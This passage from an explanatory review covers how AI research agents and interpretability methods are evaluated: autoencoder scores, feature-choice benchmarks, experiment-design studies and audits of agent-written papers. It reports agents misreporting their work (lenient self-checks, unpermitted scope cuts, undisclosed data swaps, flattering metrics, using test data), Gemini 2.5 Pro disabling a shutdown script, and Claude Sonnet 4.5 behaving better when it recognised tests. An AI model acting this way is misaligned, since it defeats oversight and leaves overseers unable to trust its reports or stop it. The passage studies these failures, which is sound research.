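Zhong and colleagues then had an agent, Claude Code, try to build a better method. It tested 78 versions in about 25.5 hours, using roughly $600 of model time. People kept the process running and offered general encouragement, but gave no advice about methods. The agent developed its method on car-buying models that had received no explanation training, and the researchers tested the final version on other models as well.

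| Models | Correct predictions, relevance patching | Correct predictions, agent's method |
|---|---|---|
| Car buying, used in the search | 80.7% | 82.7% |
| Two other kinds of decision | 79.2% | 80.6% |
| Trained to give false explanations | 78.7% | 79.5% |

The improvement carried over to models outside the search, but the confidence intervals overlap in every row. The gains in naming the right facts were larger, at 4.9, 3.0 and 1.9 points. The agent discarded more than 45 attempts, including some that used autoencoder features and attention weights, and found no new source of information. It mostly found better ways to use relevance patching, such as checking candidate rules with a program.

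### Scores for sparse autoencoders

The units of a neural network often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret one at a time. A sparse autoencoder tries to split a layer's activations h into features that each mean one thing:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed direction for one feature, and each z is the strength of that feature in the current text. Training makes the sum match h closely while keeping most of the z values at zero. Switching off feature 7 means subtracting z₇d₇ from h.

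Researchers usually want features that correspond to real concepts and help explain the model's behaviour. That is hard to measure, so they often compare autoencoders on how accurately they reconstruct h with a given number of active features. One common score, "loss recovered", puts the reconstruction back into the model and measures how much of its performance survives:

loss recovered = (L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L)

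L is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and L₀ is the loss when zeros replace them.

Suppose these losses are 2.38, 2.48 and 10. The autoencoder then recovers 98.7% of the loss. But under the first of the two invented scaling laws compared earlier, reaching a loss of 2.38 takes a million units of computation and reaching 2.48 takes only about 89,000, so the reconstruction undoes the benefit of more than nine-tenths of the training computation.

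Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, made this complaint about real autoencoders. Bushnaq estimated that putting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model usually reduced the model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, replied that the right scaling curve for such a conversion is hard to find, and that nobody knew how to evaluate an autoencoder's quality.

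Nanda's team later concluded, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), that it had relied on these scores for too long. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found designs with lower reconstruction error, but couldn't tell what the improvement meant. It learned far more from practical tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built on a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Autoencoders were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal.

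*SAEBench* (2025) combines several practical tests, including removing knowledge from a model, removing misleading correlations from a classifier, and checking for absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a more general feature's role. Better scores on the usual measures did not reliably come with better results on these tests.

An even simpler check is to run the same measurement on an untrained model. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights and found that common quality scores, including automatic ratings of how easy the features were to explain, were often similar to those for trained models. Even a random network responds differently to different words, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "cat" in an untrained model.

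If 70% of features pass a test in a trained model and 65% pass in a random one, a pass has a likelihood ratio of only 1.08, so it is weak evidence that training put the feature there. Further sanity checks published in 2026 randomized parts of the autoencoder instead of the model, and these autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several measures. An agent could include either control in an overnight run to check whether the test was severe in Mayo's sense.

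### Features that respond to a concept but don't control it

*SAEScientist-Bench* tested ten research agents on choosing features from such measurements. For each of 20 concepts, including Portuguese, cats and clinical symptoms, an agent had to pick one of 131,072 autoencoder features in a 9-billion-parameter model. The agent could write its own test texts and see how strongly features responded to them.

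The evaluators then scored three properties of the chosen feature. The first was prominence, meaning how high the feature ranked among all 131,072 by its response to texts about the concept. A score of 100 matches the feature chosen by experts. The second was selectivity, meaning how well the feature separated texts about the concept from other texts, including deliberately confusing ones. Here 100 means perfect separation and 0 means chance. The third was steering, for which the evaluators added the feature's direction to the model's activations and had GPT-4o rate how strongly the concept appeared in the output, from 0 to 4:

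steering score = 100 × max(0, (T_feature − max(T_unchanged, T_random)) / 4)

Each T is an average rating. The formula subtracts the higher of the ratings for two controls: the unchanged model, and the same model with an equally large push in a random direction. A feature's score therefore excludes any effect that any disturbance would have produced.

The best agent scored 92.91 for selectivity, close to the 98.92 of features chosen by experts. The best steering score by an agent was 31.47, compared with 57.75 for the experts' features. This gap is partly due to the agents' tools, which let them measure activations during the search but not try steering. They had to choose features based on activations, which left much of the features' causal effect unpredicted. Some of the experts' features also came from a public list of features already used for steering.

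The ten agents' average scores for selectivity and steering had a rank correlation of about 0.73, so agents that found more selective features generally found better steering ones too. But a single feature could score low on one measurement and high on another. GPT-5.6 Sol chose a Portuguese feature with perfect selectivity but such weak activations that it scored only 3.97 for prominence. The same feature scored 88.8 for steering, slightly better than the expert's 85.0. An agent that ranked features by the strength of their response would have discarded it.

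Agents could also misread the measurement itself. Claude Opus 5 tested a candidate Portuguese feature on matched sentences and found that it responded more strongly to English (4.50) than to Portuguese (3.81). It chose the feature anyway, and steering with it produced no Portuguese in the examples the evaluators examined. On another task, the same agent found a feature that responded strongly to sentences about cats, but the phrase "Copycat killer" produced an even stronger response. The agent correctly concluded that the feature detected the letters "cat" and rejected it.

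Steering can damage a model's writing, which the main score doesn't measure. For real-estate listings, Kimi K3 chose a broader feature than some of the other agents did. This feature steered the model more strongly, but the share of outputs that broke down into poor text rose from 32.5% to 52.5%. A team that wanted fewer false answers would have to check that its intervention hadn't simply made the model write poorly.

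### Explanations graded by a language model

A language model can describe a feature by reading the texts that activate it. Another model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active, and the accuracy of those predictions is the description's score. This is quick enough to apply to a whole dictionary of features. But the score measures only how well the description predicts activation, so a description can score well without accurately describing the feature's effect on the output.

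In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) use a language model instead of people to test how interpretable a statistical model is. The statistical models they test make predictions from tables of data, as a formula for predicting house prices does. Earlier researchers asked people to predict such a model's behaviour. Singh, Tan and colleagues give GPT-4o a printed description of the model and ask it, for example, what the model predicts for a given input. Most of the questions have numerical answers that a program can check.

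They then had coding agents invent new kinds of model that would predict well and pass these tests. The agents worked with 43 tests, and another 157 remained hidden until the end. One of the new models passed 71% of the hidden tests, which makes it unlikely that the agents had simply written the answers to the first 43 into the descriptions. That model predicted almost as accurately as a leading black-box model that passed only 17% of the hidden tests.

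Singh and colleagues claim that the new models are interpretable to AI agents. A language model is the right kind of reader to test that claim, so it isn't standing in for another reader. The same score would be a proxy if someone cited it as evidence that doctors or loan officers could understand the models. Data-analysis agents given the new models also scored 8% to 73% higher on a separate benchmark, though GPT-4o graded those analyses too.

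Some newer tools produce explanations directly from the activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithful explanations, but the descriptions still became more informative as training went on. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then checked the audit findings with independent methods rather than relying on the descriptions alone.

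### Agreement with published explanations

When an agent explains what a model's parts do, someone has to check its explanations. The obvious shortcut is to give the agent a model that people have already analysed and compare its answers with theirs. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* tries this on six published analyses of circuits, which are groups of components that together perform a task. One circuit finishes the sentence about Mary and John, and another keeps track of which object is in which box.

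The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, examined each component's attention patterns, ran activation patching and revised its hypotheses, using an average of 14.2 tool calls per component. GPT-5 then compared the agent's explanations with the published ones. The agent often agreed with the experts, but so did a language model that read only a fixed batch of results, and neither was consistently better.

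Some of the agreement may have come from memory. When the researchers asked Claude about the Mary-and-John circuit without giving it any experiments, it listed individual attention heads and what each one does. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the published work. For the circuit that tracks objects in boxes, Claude could guess a similar mechanism from the task alone. Agreement is weak evidence of good research if an agent would often have agreed without doing any research.

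The researchers tested how much the agent relied on its experiments by mixing real results with shuffled ones. Its accuracy on the Mary-and-John task changed little until shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply, which shows that the agent used the evidence. Its earlier stability is harder to interpret, because the agent may have remembered the answer or recovered the real pattern from noisy data.

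The published explanations are not always a reliable standard either. Earlier work described one attention head as attending to the previous word. On 150 samples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the preceding word fragment only 42% of the time. An agent that described the head more accurately would have lost marks for contradicting the published explanation.

The researchers therefore propose a measure that doesn't require a published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. For each pair of heads, the researchers exchange the weights that determine which tokens each head attends to, then separately those that determine what information it passes on. They define the distance between the two heads as the average change in the model's next-word probabilities.

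A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. For each head, let a be its average distance to its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. Its score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

which is close to 1 for a head that fits its group well and negative for one that would fit better elsewhere. On the five tasks measured this way, the experts' groupings averaged between 0.02 and 0.21 and random groupings between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent's averages ran from −0.13 to 0.07. Groupings with better scores also tended to agree more with the experts on four tasks, but on the fifth there was almost no relation.

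This measure relies on interventions, so unused information can't be mistaken for a function. But it covers less than the original comparison did. If the agent grouped the right heads together but described their job wrongly, the grouping would get the same score.

### Pragmatic interpretability

Despite these failures, Nanda and colleagues think interpretability researchers need proxies. They think researchers can easily fool themselves without an objective task to test their ideas on, and that future AI systems, which are their real concern, are rarely available to study directly. Their team has therefore moved away from reverse-engineering whole networks. It now starts from a practical goal, picks a proxy task that it can measure on today's models, and tries the simplest methods first.

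They ask whether success on a proxy task would make them believe they had come closer to the goal. Lower reconstruction error failed this test because nobody could say what a given reduction made possible. A better task is to give a model a hidden goal and see whether other researchers can discover it. Predicting how a model will respond to a change can also serve as a proxy task, since someone who understands the model should be able to do it.

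Their main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour on existing tests, apparently because it recognised that they were tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with that recognition, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The correction was only partial, so the true rate may not be 8%. But even without a full account of how the model worked, the intervention showed that the original score of zero was a poor proxy for good behaviour.

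Sometimes the direct experiment also takes the least work. Nanda's team wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked to finish a set of mathematics problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested it was confused about which instruction mattered more. The researchers rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown came first, and the model then always complied. This tested the suspected cause directly, without access to the model's internals.

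Nanda and colleagues accept that a proxy task can mislead. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" might score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss real deception. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review that supports the new approach, describes this as the main risk, since a proxy becomes less informative the harder people work to improve their scores on it. Nanda and colleagues recommend regularly trying to break the proxy and replacing it when it stops tracking the goal. A commenter on their post objects that the most important discoveries usually come from curiosity, before anyone can say how they will be useful. Nanda and colleagues agree that this may be true and that some researchers should work that way.

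Anthropic has since made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that its interpretability team used to aim mainly to fully understand neural networks, and now puts more effort into work likely to help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to catch bad behaviour by reading what they write. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

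## Do agents choose informative cheap experiments?

Suppose the overnight agent had switched its feature off in the large model, and people had checked 50 answers with the feature on and 50 with it off. If switching it off really cuts the rate of false answers from 20% to 15%, an experiment of this size would have only about a one in ten chance of detecting a statistically significant fall. Finding no significant fall would therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 0.93, which moves a 50% prior to 48%. That result would have given the agent almost no reason to drop the idea, however carefully it had run the experiment.

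Anyone can do this calculation before the experiment starts. An agent's choice of experiments that could change someone's mind is therefore a matter of judgement, separate from its skill at writing code.

### 415 small experiments

*RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) tested this judgement in six recent models. Each model read seven new papers on language processing, along with their code, and for each paper proposed five cheap experiments to show whether a new direction deserved a larger study. It did this once alone and once as a team of copies that drafted, criticised and merged proposals. One model's provider refused its requests on one paper, which left 83 sets of five, or 415 experiments.

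For each experiment, the model registered a hypothesis and a threshold that the result had to pass. It then gave the probability of passing and ranked its five proposals. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote the code for all the experiments and attempted every one, including those ranked last, whose results researchers would normally never learn. Each experiment had at most 45 minutes on one machine, usually with a single A100 graphics processor. Kanke had results for 412 of the 415.

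Three models audited the results and judged 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. An experiment was sound if the code ran it as registered and produced valid evidence. Only 73 of the 194 also went beyond the original paper in a way few researchers would have thought of. On one paper, all eight attempts by the four larger models began by checking the same argument in the same way. Still, a model working alone produced about 13 sound, valuable and new experiments per $100.

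A sound experiment can still fail to answer its question, so three models reviewed each result as evidence about the hypothesis. Kanke counted a result as informative if at least two of them judged the evidence to be for, against or mixed. A result was inconclusive if it was consistent with both no effect and an effect large enough to matter, or if something the test relied on had failed. In the table, the first figure is for the model alone and the second for the team.

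| Model | Sound, valuable and new, out of five | Informative, among sound experiments | Passed own threshold, among sound experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.6 / 3.3 | 55% / 55% | 24% / 16% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.4 / 2.9 | 67% / 80% | 57% / 53% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3 / 3.1 | 87% / 72% | 53% / 44% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.0 / 3.7 | 61% / 88% | 27% / 33% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.7 / 2.0 | 33% / 44% | 33% / 25% |
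| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.1 / 1.0 | 39% / 45% | 39% / 38% |

GPT-6 Luna, one of the two smaller models, proposed sound experiments as often as GPT-6.1 Sol, but only 38% of Luna's sound experiments were informative, compared with 74% of Sol's. The same two models wrote the code for both sets of experiments, so the gap probably comes from the experiments' design. An audit that checked only whether the code followed the plan would have missed this gap.

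All four larger models did better on this measure than the two smaller ones, but some still left many questions open. Only 55% of GPT-6 Astra's sound experiments were informative. Astra and Sol together proposed two thirds of the experiments that went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way. The questions behind those experiments may be harder to settle in 45 minutes, although Sol settled its questions more often than Astra did.

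### How the threshold decides what succeeds

Luna and Sol passed their own thresholds about equally often, even though Sol's results were informative twice as often. Passing depends heavily on how the agent sets the threshold. Astra and Sol usually required one end of a confidence interval to clear the threshold, while the other models usually required only the estimate to clear it. Among sound experiments, 45% passed when the agent used a plain estimate and 22% when it used an interval.

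In one case, four attempts tested whether a model's own prediction errors damage its output more than random errors of the same size. All three reviewers read all four results as support for the hypothesis. Three attempts passed a threshold of a 5-percentage-point difference, and the fourth failed one of 8 points.

To see how the choice of experiment affects the evidence, suppose an experiment estimates an effect with a standard error of 2 points, and the true effect is either 6 points or zero.

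| Threshold | Passes if the effect is 6 points | Passes if there is no effect | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Likelihood ratio of a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate above 0 | 99.9% | 50% | 2 | 0.003 |
| Whole 95% interval above 0 | 85% | 2.5% | 34 | 0.15 |
| Estimate above 5 | 69% | 0.6% | 111 | 0.31 |
| Estimate above 8 | 16% | 0.003% | about 5,000 | 0.84 |

With a threshold of 0, the experiment nearly always passes when the effect is real, but it also passes half the time when there is no effect. With a threshold of 8, a pass would be overwhelming evidence of an effect, but the experiment usually fails whether or not the effect is real. A reader who sees the estimate can learn much more than one who sees only "pass" or "fail". For example, an estimate of exactly 6 points falls below the threshold of 8, yet it is 90 times more probable if the effect is 6 points than if it is zero.

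Kanke's reviewers found the same mismatch in real results. Half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold were informative, mostly as evidence against the hypothesis, and a fifth of those that passed were inconclusive. Rewarding agents for successful experiments would therefore encourage easy thresholds.

### Forecasts and rankings

Kanke evaluated the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The agents scored 0.192, better than the 0.240 they would have scored by always giving the pass rate from the other papers.

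However, a fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the five plans, forecast about as well as the agent did. The agent had also searched the literature and could read the code, but this gave it no measurable advantage. That may be partly because each plan had to be complete enough for another model to carry out, so the plans may have contained most of the information the agent had.

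The agents' first choice was also the experiment the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. This is weak evidence of good judgement, because choosing whichever experiment the agent wrote down first worked about as well. The agent's ranking did 3 percentage points better, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 points worse to 15 points better.

The agents also tended to give higher ranks to experiments that were likely to pass. Their top choices passed 47% of the time and their last choices 29%. The agents may have favoured easy tests, but the auditors also preferred sound experiments that had passed, mostly because those gave clearer evidence.

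The rankings support only limited conclusions. The agents knew that every experiment would run, so their rankings did not affect which ones ran. The auditors were also language models, and two of them had competed in the study. They agreed poorly on whether the code followed the plan, though in a small check they caught 8 of 10 planted defects. Kanke also did not compare the agents with human researchers, who might rank such experiments no better.

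The five experiments cost only a few dollars each, so a team can run them all and ignore the agent's ranking. It can't do that with the $10,000 target experiment. The team would depend on the ranking most in that case, which this study didn't test.

### Underpowered papers

Kanke's agents filled in a form, and other models did the programming. In ResearchArena, the set-up that Zhang and colleagues built for their 117 papers, each agent also had to run its own experiments and decide when it had enough evidence. Two of the researchers checked each paper against its files. They recorded whether the experiments were underpowered and whether the work departed from the agent's plan, for instance by omitting a planned comparison.

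| Agent | Experiments planned per paper | Underpowered | Departed from the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 10.6 | 25.6% | 17.9% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 5.7 | 41.0% | 20.5% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 13.2 | 82.1% | 33.3% |
| All 117 papers | 9.8 | 49.6% | 23.9% |

The agents knew their time limit and hardware when they made these plans. Kimi Code planned the most experiments but spent the least time on each paper, 4.1 hours on average compared with 13.0 for Claude Code. Codex planned fewer than half as many experiments as Kimi Code, but they were often too narrow. One of its papers used only one model and one small dataset to test a method for classifying damaged images. Codex's figure also includes papers openly labeled as pilots, which Zhang and colleagues counted as underpowered if the evidence was limited.

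All three agents tended to compare their methods with older methods, even when their own papers mentioned newer ones. A method may beat one from several years ago without improving on the current best, so this comparison is the kind of easy test that worries Mayo.

On topics that needed a graphics processor, 56% of the papers were underpowered, compared with 40% on other topics, which could mean that limited computing power kept the experiments small. Zhang and colleagues therefore had Codex repeat the eight graphics-processor topics on eight H100s instead of one A6000, a slower card with less memory. (One part of their paper mentions only a single H100.) The average review score fell slightly, with scores rising on three topics, staying the same on one and falling on four.

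This suggests that compute was not the main limit on quality, at least for Codex. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because there were only three papers per topic on each kind of hardware. Review scores also don't directly measure statistical power, and Zhang and colleagues don't report whether fewer papers were underpowered on the faster machines.

These models are now several releases old. Kanke's auditors judged 369 of 415 experiments by newer models sound, but those experiments were much smaller and had separate programmers, so they don't show that the newer models would manage a whole project better. Nine frontier agents wrote 135 papers for *Into the Unknown*, and none met all the scientists' conditions.

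### Six days on an open question

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents much more time and money. They call their method a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as an unpublished study without seeing the study, and the researchers who ran that study grade the result. The two questions were whether changes to a language model's weights can measure and control its personality traits, and how to build the detector for tabular models described earlier.

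The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The authors graded the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Yet they thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents had trouble choosing experiments that would test those hypotheses fairly.

The personality agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. After five hours it had some basic positive results from the first, so it settled on that method and ignored the other two. The detector agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never looked for another, though it had 110 hours left. Both started with their most ambitious idea and moved to weaker ones as small tests came out negative. A negative result is little reason to move on if the test misses most real effects, as with the 50 answers in the overnight example.

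Artificial data also made the detector look better than it was. The detector agent eventually recommended a simple method that worked with any model. According to Viet Nguyen's review, this method scored 0.76 on artificially altered data but only 0.60 on data with real changes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Nguyen had wanted more real datasets, and plenty were available.

The agents received warnings about these problems. They had several automatic reviewers, one of which they ran themselves. That reviewer objected that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage", and Nguyen later made much the same criticism. In fifteen rounds, the reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. David Africa, who graded the personality paper, observed that its agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting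 as it discarded each one".

Nguyen praised the detector paper's honesty about its limitations but still gave it the lowest possible grade, which suggests that honest reporting is not enough. The agent described its weak experiments carefully, but it had spent about 40% of its model budget when it finished and could have used the rest to run stronger ones. The personality agent had spent just over a third of its budget.

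The personality agent did run one test that a false claim would fail, but only late, after an automatic reviewer had rejected its first draft and asked for stronger evidence. The agent compared its method with a rival that received the same amount of training. The comparison overturned the paper's main claim, and the agent accepted the result.

### Is the scaffold to blame?

A model works inside a scaffold, the software and instructions that give it tools, restate its goals and determine when it stops. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news report, says some experts think a scaffold with tighter constraints would have solved some of these problems. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their collaborators whether a stronger scaffold could fix a failure of this kind. Three said yes, eight said maybe and one said no.

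A bug in the scaffold forced it to restart the detector agent's session 14 times and the personality agent's five times, and each restart lost some of the agent's context. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the two papers had similar weaknesses despite the different numbers of restarts.

They also repeated the detector task with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's Codex software. This agent spent its entire $3,000 in just over two days. It used most of the money trying out hypotheses and had little left when it began to test its best candidate on a larger scale. It did use a dataset with real changes, which was an improvement, but its experiments were still underpowered. A larger budget alone probably wouldn't have fixed the problem, since the other agent had too much money left.

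The second scaffold makes it less likely that the first one caused the failures, but a scaffold designed for this kind of research might still do better. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, call the findings tentative and plan to test more papers, newer models and better scaffolds. They also acknowledge that their well-known position in the debate about self-improving AI could have influenced how they designed and interpreted the study. They want people who disagree with them to join the core team for future evaluations.

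### When someone else chooses the measure

These results look very different from those in TasteVal, where the best model needed less than half as much computation as human experts to reach the same score. In TasteVal, the agent could use a validation score to catch its mistakes. In the shadow evaluations, the agents were given a question and had to choose the data, the comparison and how much evidence would count as an answer, with no automatic check on bad choices.

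The results most naturally suggest that agents do well when someone gives them the measure and worse when they must choose it. Jaffe and Sherburn's models also did worse when they couldn't see the score, and Hall and Myers found a similar gap in political science between designing a study and choosing its question. But the comparison between TasteVal and the shadow evaluations is imperfect, because TasteVal's best model is newer than the one Kirgis and colleagues used, and because small improvements can raise a score even when a conference reviewer would find them uninteresting.

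A measurable goal isn't always enough, either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an evaluation in which agents tried to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they hadn't seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of processor time, but their best attempts reached only 15% of the human method's improvement. TasteVal's efficient solutions mostly combined published techniques, so agents may also need a problem that known techniques can solve.

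The overnight team could give its agent a task closer to TasteVal's. The team would have to specify that people judge which answers are false and say how large a fall would matter. It could then ask the agent to calculate, before each run, how likely the experiment is to detect a fall of that size. For a five-point fall and 50 answers on each side, the agent would have calculated a chance of about 10%, and could have planned a larger sample before using any processor time.

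## Do agents report what they changed?

If the overnight agent planned a large sample but ran a small one, the team could judge the result correctly only if the report gave the true sample size. Several evaluations have compared agents' papers with the code and logs behind them, and for most agents the two often don't match.

### Fifteen problems with the rules stated in advance

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee and colleagues asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. This produced 15 problems that an agent could tackle using only code, on subjects from quantum computing to colour perception. About half have no score to maximise. One is to find how much hardware noise a quantum method can tolerate before its output fails, and the agent has to work out which experiment would show this.

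Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a specification. The specification listed what the agent had to keep fixed, what it could change, which files to hand in and what would count as success. It also set rules of conduct, including that the agent had to trace every number in its paper to a log entry. The grading covered only conditions stated in the specification, so an agent that dropped a required experiment had been told to run it.

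The agents also had few practical reasons to cut corners. Six of the problems came with eight H200 processors, the rest came with a 32-thread server, and none had a time limit. When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it up to five times and had it check whether its work was complete. Nine agents produced 135 papers in 1,943 hours, about 14 hours per paper.

GPT-6 Astra then graded each submission four times against three sets of conditions, called gates. The integrity gate required that the work be free of fabrication and unverifiable claims, the completeness gate that all the necessary material be there, and the sufficiency gate that the results meet the scientist's conditions for success. A condition counted as met only if the model judged it met in at least three of the four gradings, and a submission had to meet every condition in a gate to pass it.

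No submission passed all three gates, and 114 of the 135 failed on integrity. A paper can appear in several rows of this table.

| Integrity failure | Papers, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| The paper doesn't match the code or protocol | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent never completed | 68 |
| The agent used held-out test data during development | 23 |
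| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| The paper misreports the results of an existing method | 15 |
| The agent typed in results and presented them as computed | 2 |

By this grading, about half of the papers claimed some work that the agent had never completed. Outright invention of results was rare.

Requiring a paper to meet every condition can make small lapses look worse than they are. An agent that met each of 20 independent conditions 95% of the time would meet all of them only 36% of the time. Lee and colleagues therefore also counted the papers that met at least 90% of the integrity conditions. The three best agents did better by this measure, but the other six still had no passing papers, so a single missed detail doesn't explain their failures.

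### What 64 runs looked like from the inside

Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs by hand, drawn from seven of the nine agents and excluding GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. In 58 of these runs, the agent treated a narrow check as proof that it had met a broader requirement. In 34, it recognised an unmet requirement but stopped short of meeting it, either reporting the shortfall or settling for a weaker solution. In 21, it reduced the scope of the work without permission.

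In one case of lenient checking, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at each of two settings, but the script that launched the experiments included them at only one. Fable then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, using the launch script instead of the original plan as the list of expected experiments. The program reported "41/41" runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. Fable kept relying on this checker in later reviews and never compared it with the plan.

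In another run, Claude Opus 4.8 searched its paper for compilation errors and leftover placeholders, found none, and reported that every check had passed. But a table in the paper listed only 17 of the 27 features the method used, which the agent noticed about 300 steps later. By the end of the run, it had read the text and found nine substantive errors that its automatic searches had missed.

Papers are often more accurate when the agent stops before reaching its goal. GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the existing one on a standard split of the data but did worse when fitted to the full dataset and on all three new materials. The method also missed its target for data efficiency. After many attempts to improve it, the agent gave up without getting the result the scientist wanted, but it reported these limitations in the paper.

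Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, reduced scope much more often than other models did, in 12 of 17 hand-read runs compared with 9 of 47. Kimi K3 reduced scope in all five of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of twelve. The only six runs without lenient self-checking were all Sol's. These samples are small, and the agents did not all work on the same problems.

### Cuts that made sense

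Some of the 21 cuts were reasonable. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to compare several ways of choosing where to take measurements, running each with ten random seeds. One method uses a fixed grid and involves no chance, so the agent ran it once. Lee and colleagues counted this as scope reduction because the task required repeated runs, but all ten runs would have given the same result.

The agent misreported this cut, which was worse than making it. It had counted one run for the grid and ten for each of the other main methods. About a hundred steps later, it wrote in its log that every main method had ten seeds on every test function.

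In a quantum-computing task, the same model had to test a new method on two hardware layouts. On one layout, the method should have needed no extra operations, so its results should have matched those of an existing run. The agent confirmed this on two of the four benchmarks, reused existing results for the two that needed the most computation, and explained this in its log. People who demand validation would ask for something close to this, since the agent had tested its substitute in similar cases. But in its final checklist, the agent marked the method as tested on all four benchmarks with both layouts, after a check that covered only one layout.

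A third case is harder to judge. To save computation, Claude Opus 4.8 studied how energy passes between laser beams using simulations half the usual length. It had said in advance that these should reproduce published results to within an error of 0.30, but they failed at two of four points, with a worst error of 0.81. The agent then argued that the test had been wrong because the effect depends on length. It compared the short simulations with a theory calculated for the same length instead, and three of the four points passed.

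The physical argument may well be right, but the agent replaced a test of whether half length was a good proxy for full length with a test of whether the theory works at half length. The agent did state in its paper that the declared test had failed, so this was a declared change by the standard that Goldacre and colleagues applied to clinical trials.

A count of scope cuts doesn't show how often agents hid them, because an agent may report a cut accurately or inaccurately whether or not the cut was sensible.

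### Tests designed to expose quiet substitutions

*Into the Unknown* compares papers with files after the work is finished. A year earlier, in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) designed tasks in which particular kinds of misconduct would leave a visible trace. They tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a study from idea to finished paper.

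The researchers invented a new task so that the systems couldn't have seen the answers in training. The data are rows of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule labels each row "accept" or "reject". The rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The systems had to develop a program that learns to classify the rows.

To check for cheating with test data, Luo and colleagues secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. Even a program that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only about 80% or 70%, so a clearly higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels during training.

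Neither system did this, but both sometimes used only part of the supplied data or generated their own. The AI Scientist v2 did so in 5 of its 20 runs and reported 100% accuracy in three of them, which is possible on new data without the reversed labels. Agent Laboratory did so in 2 of its 20 runs. In one, it tested on a subset and scored 71%, just above the limit of 70%. In the other, it generated its own dataset, which it described in its logs as a way to speed up training or prototyping. That run scored 66%, so the score alone would not have raised suspicion.

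Neither of the two Agent Laboratory papers disclosed the change, and The AI Scientist's papers sometimes didn't either. The agents made these swaps at least partly for speed.

A second experiment tested whether the systems would report only the score that made them look better. Luo and colleagues defined two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many different colours. They then reversed some test labels so that one measure gave a lower score than the other.

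Agent Laboratory's choice of measure mostly followed the order in the instructions. When the shape measure was listed first, the system reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the 10 in which the colour measure was more flattering. When the colour measure was listed first, it reported both measures in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it reported only the shape measure, which was the more flattering one, but three runs are too few to show a pattern. The AI Scientist v2 ignored both measures in 16 of 40 runs and reported something else, such as its training loss or a measure it had made up. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system chose measures to mislead.

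The systems also had to pick four datasets from a list of 20. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across difficulty levels when the list left out the best previous score on each dataset, with 18% of its choices coming from the easiest fifth. When the list included those scores, that share rose to 47%. It may have picked datasets for their high scores without inferring that high scores meant the datasets were easy.

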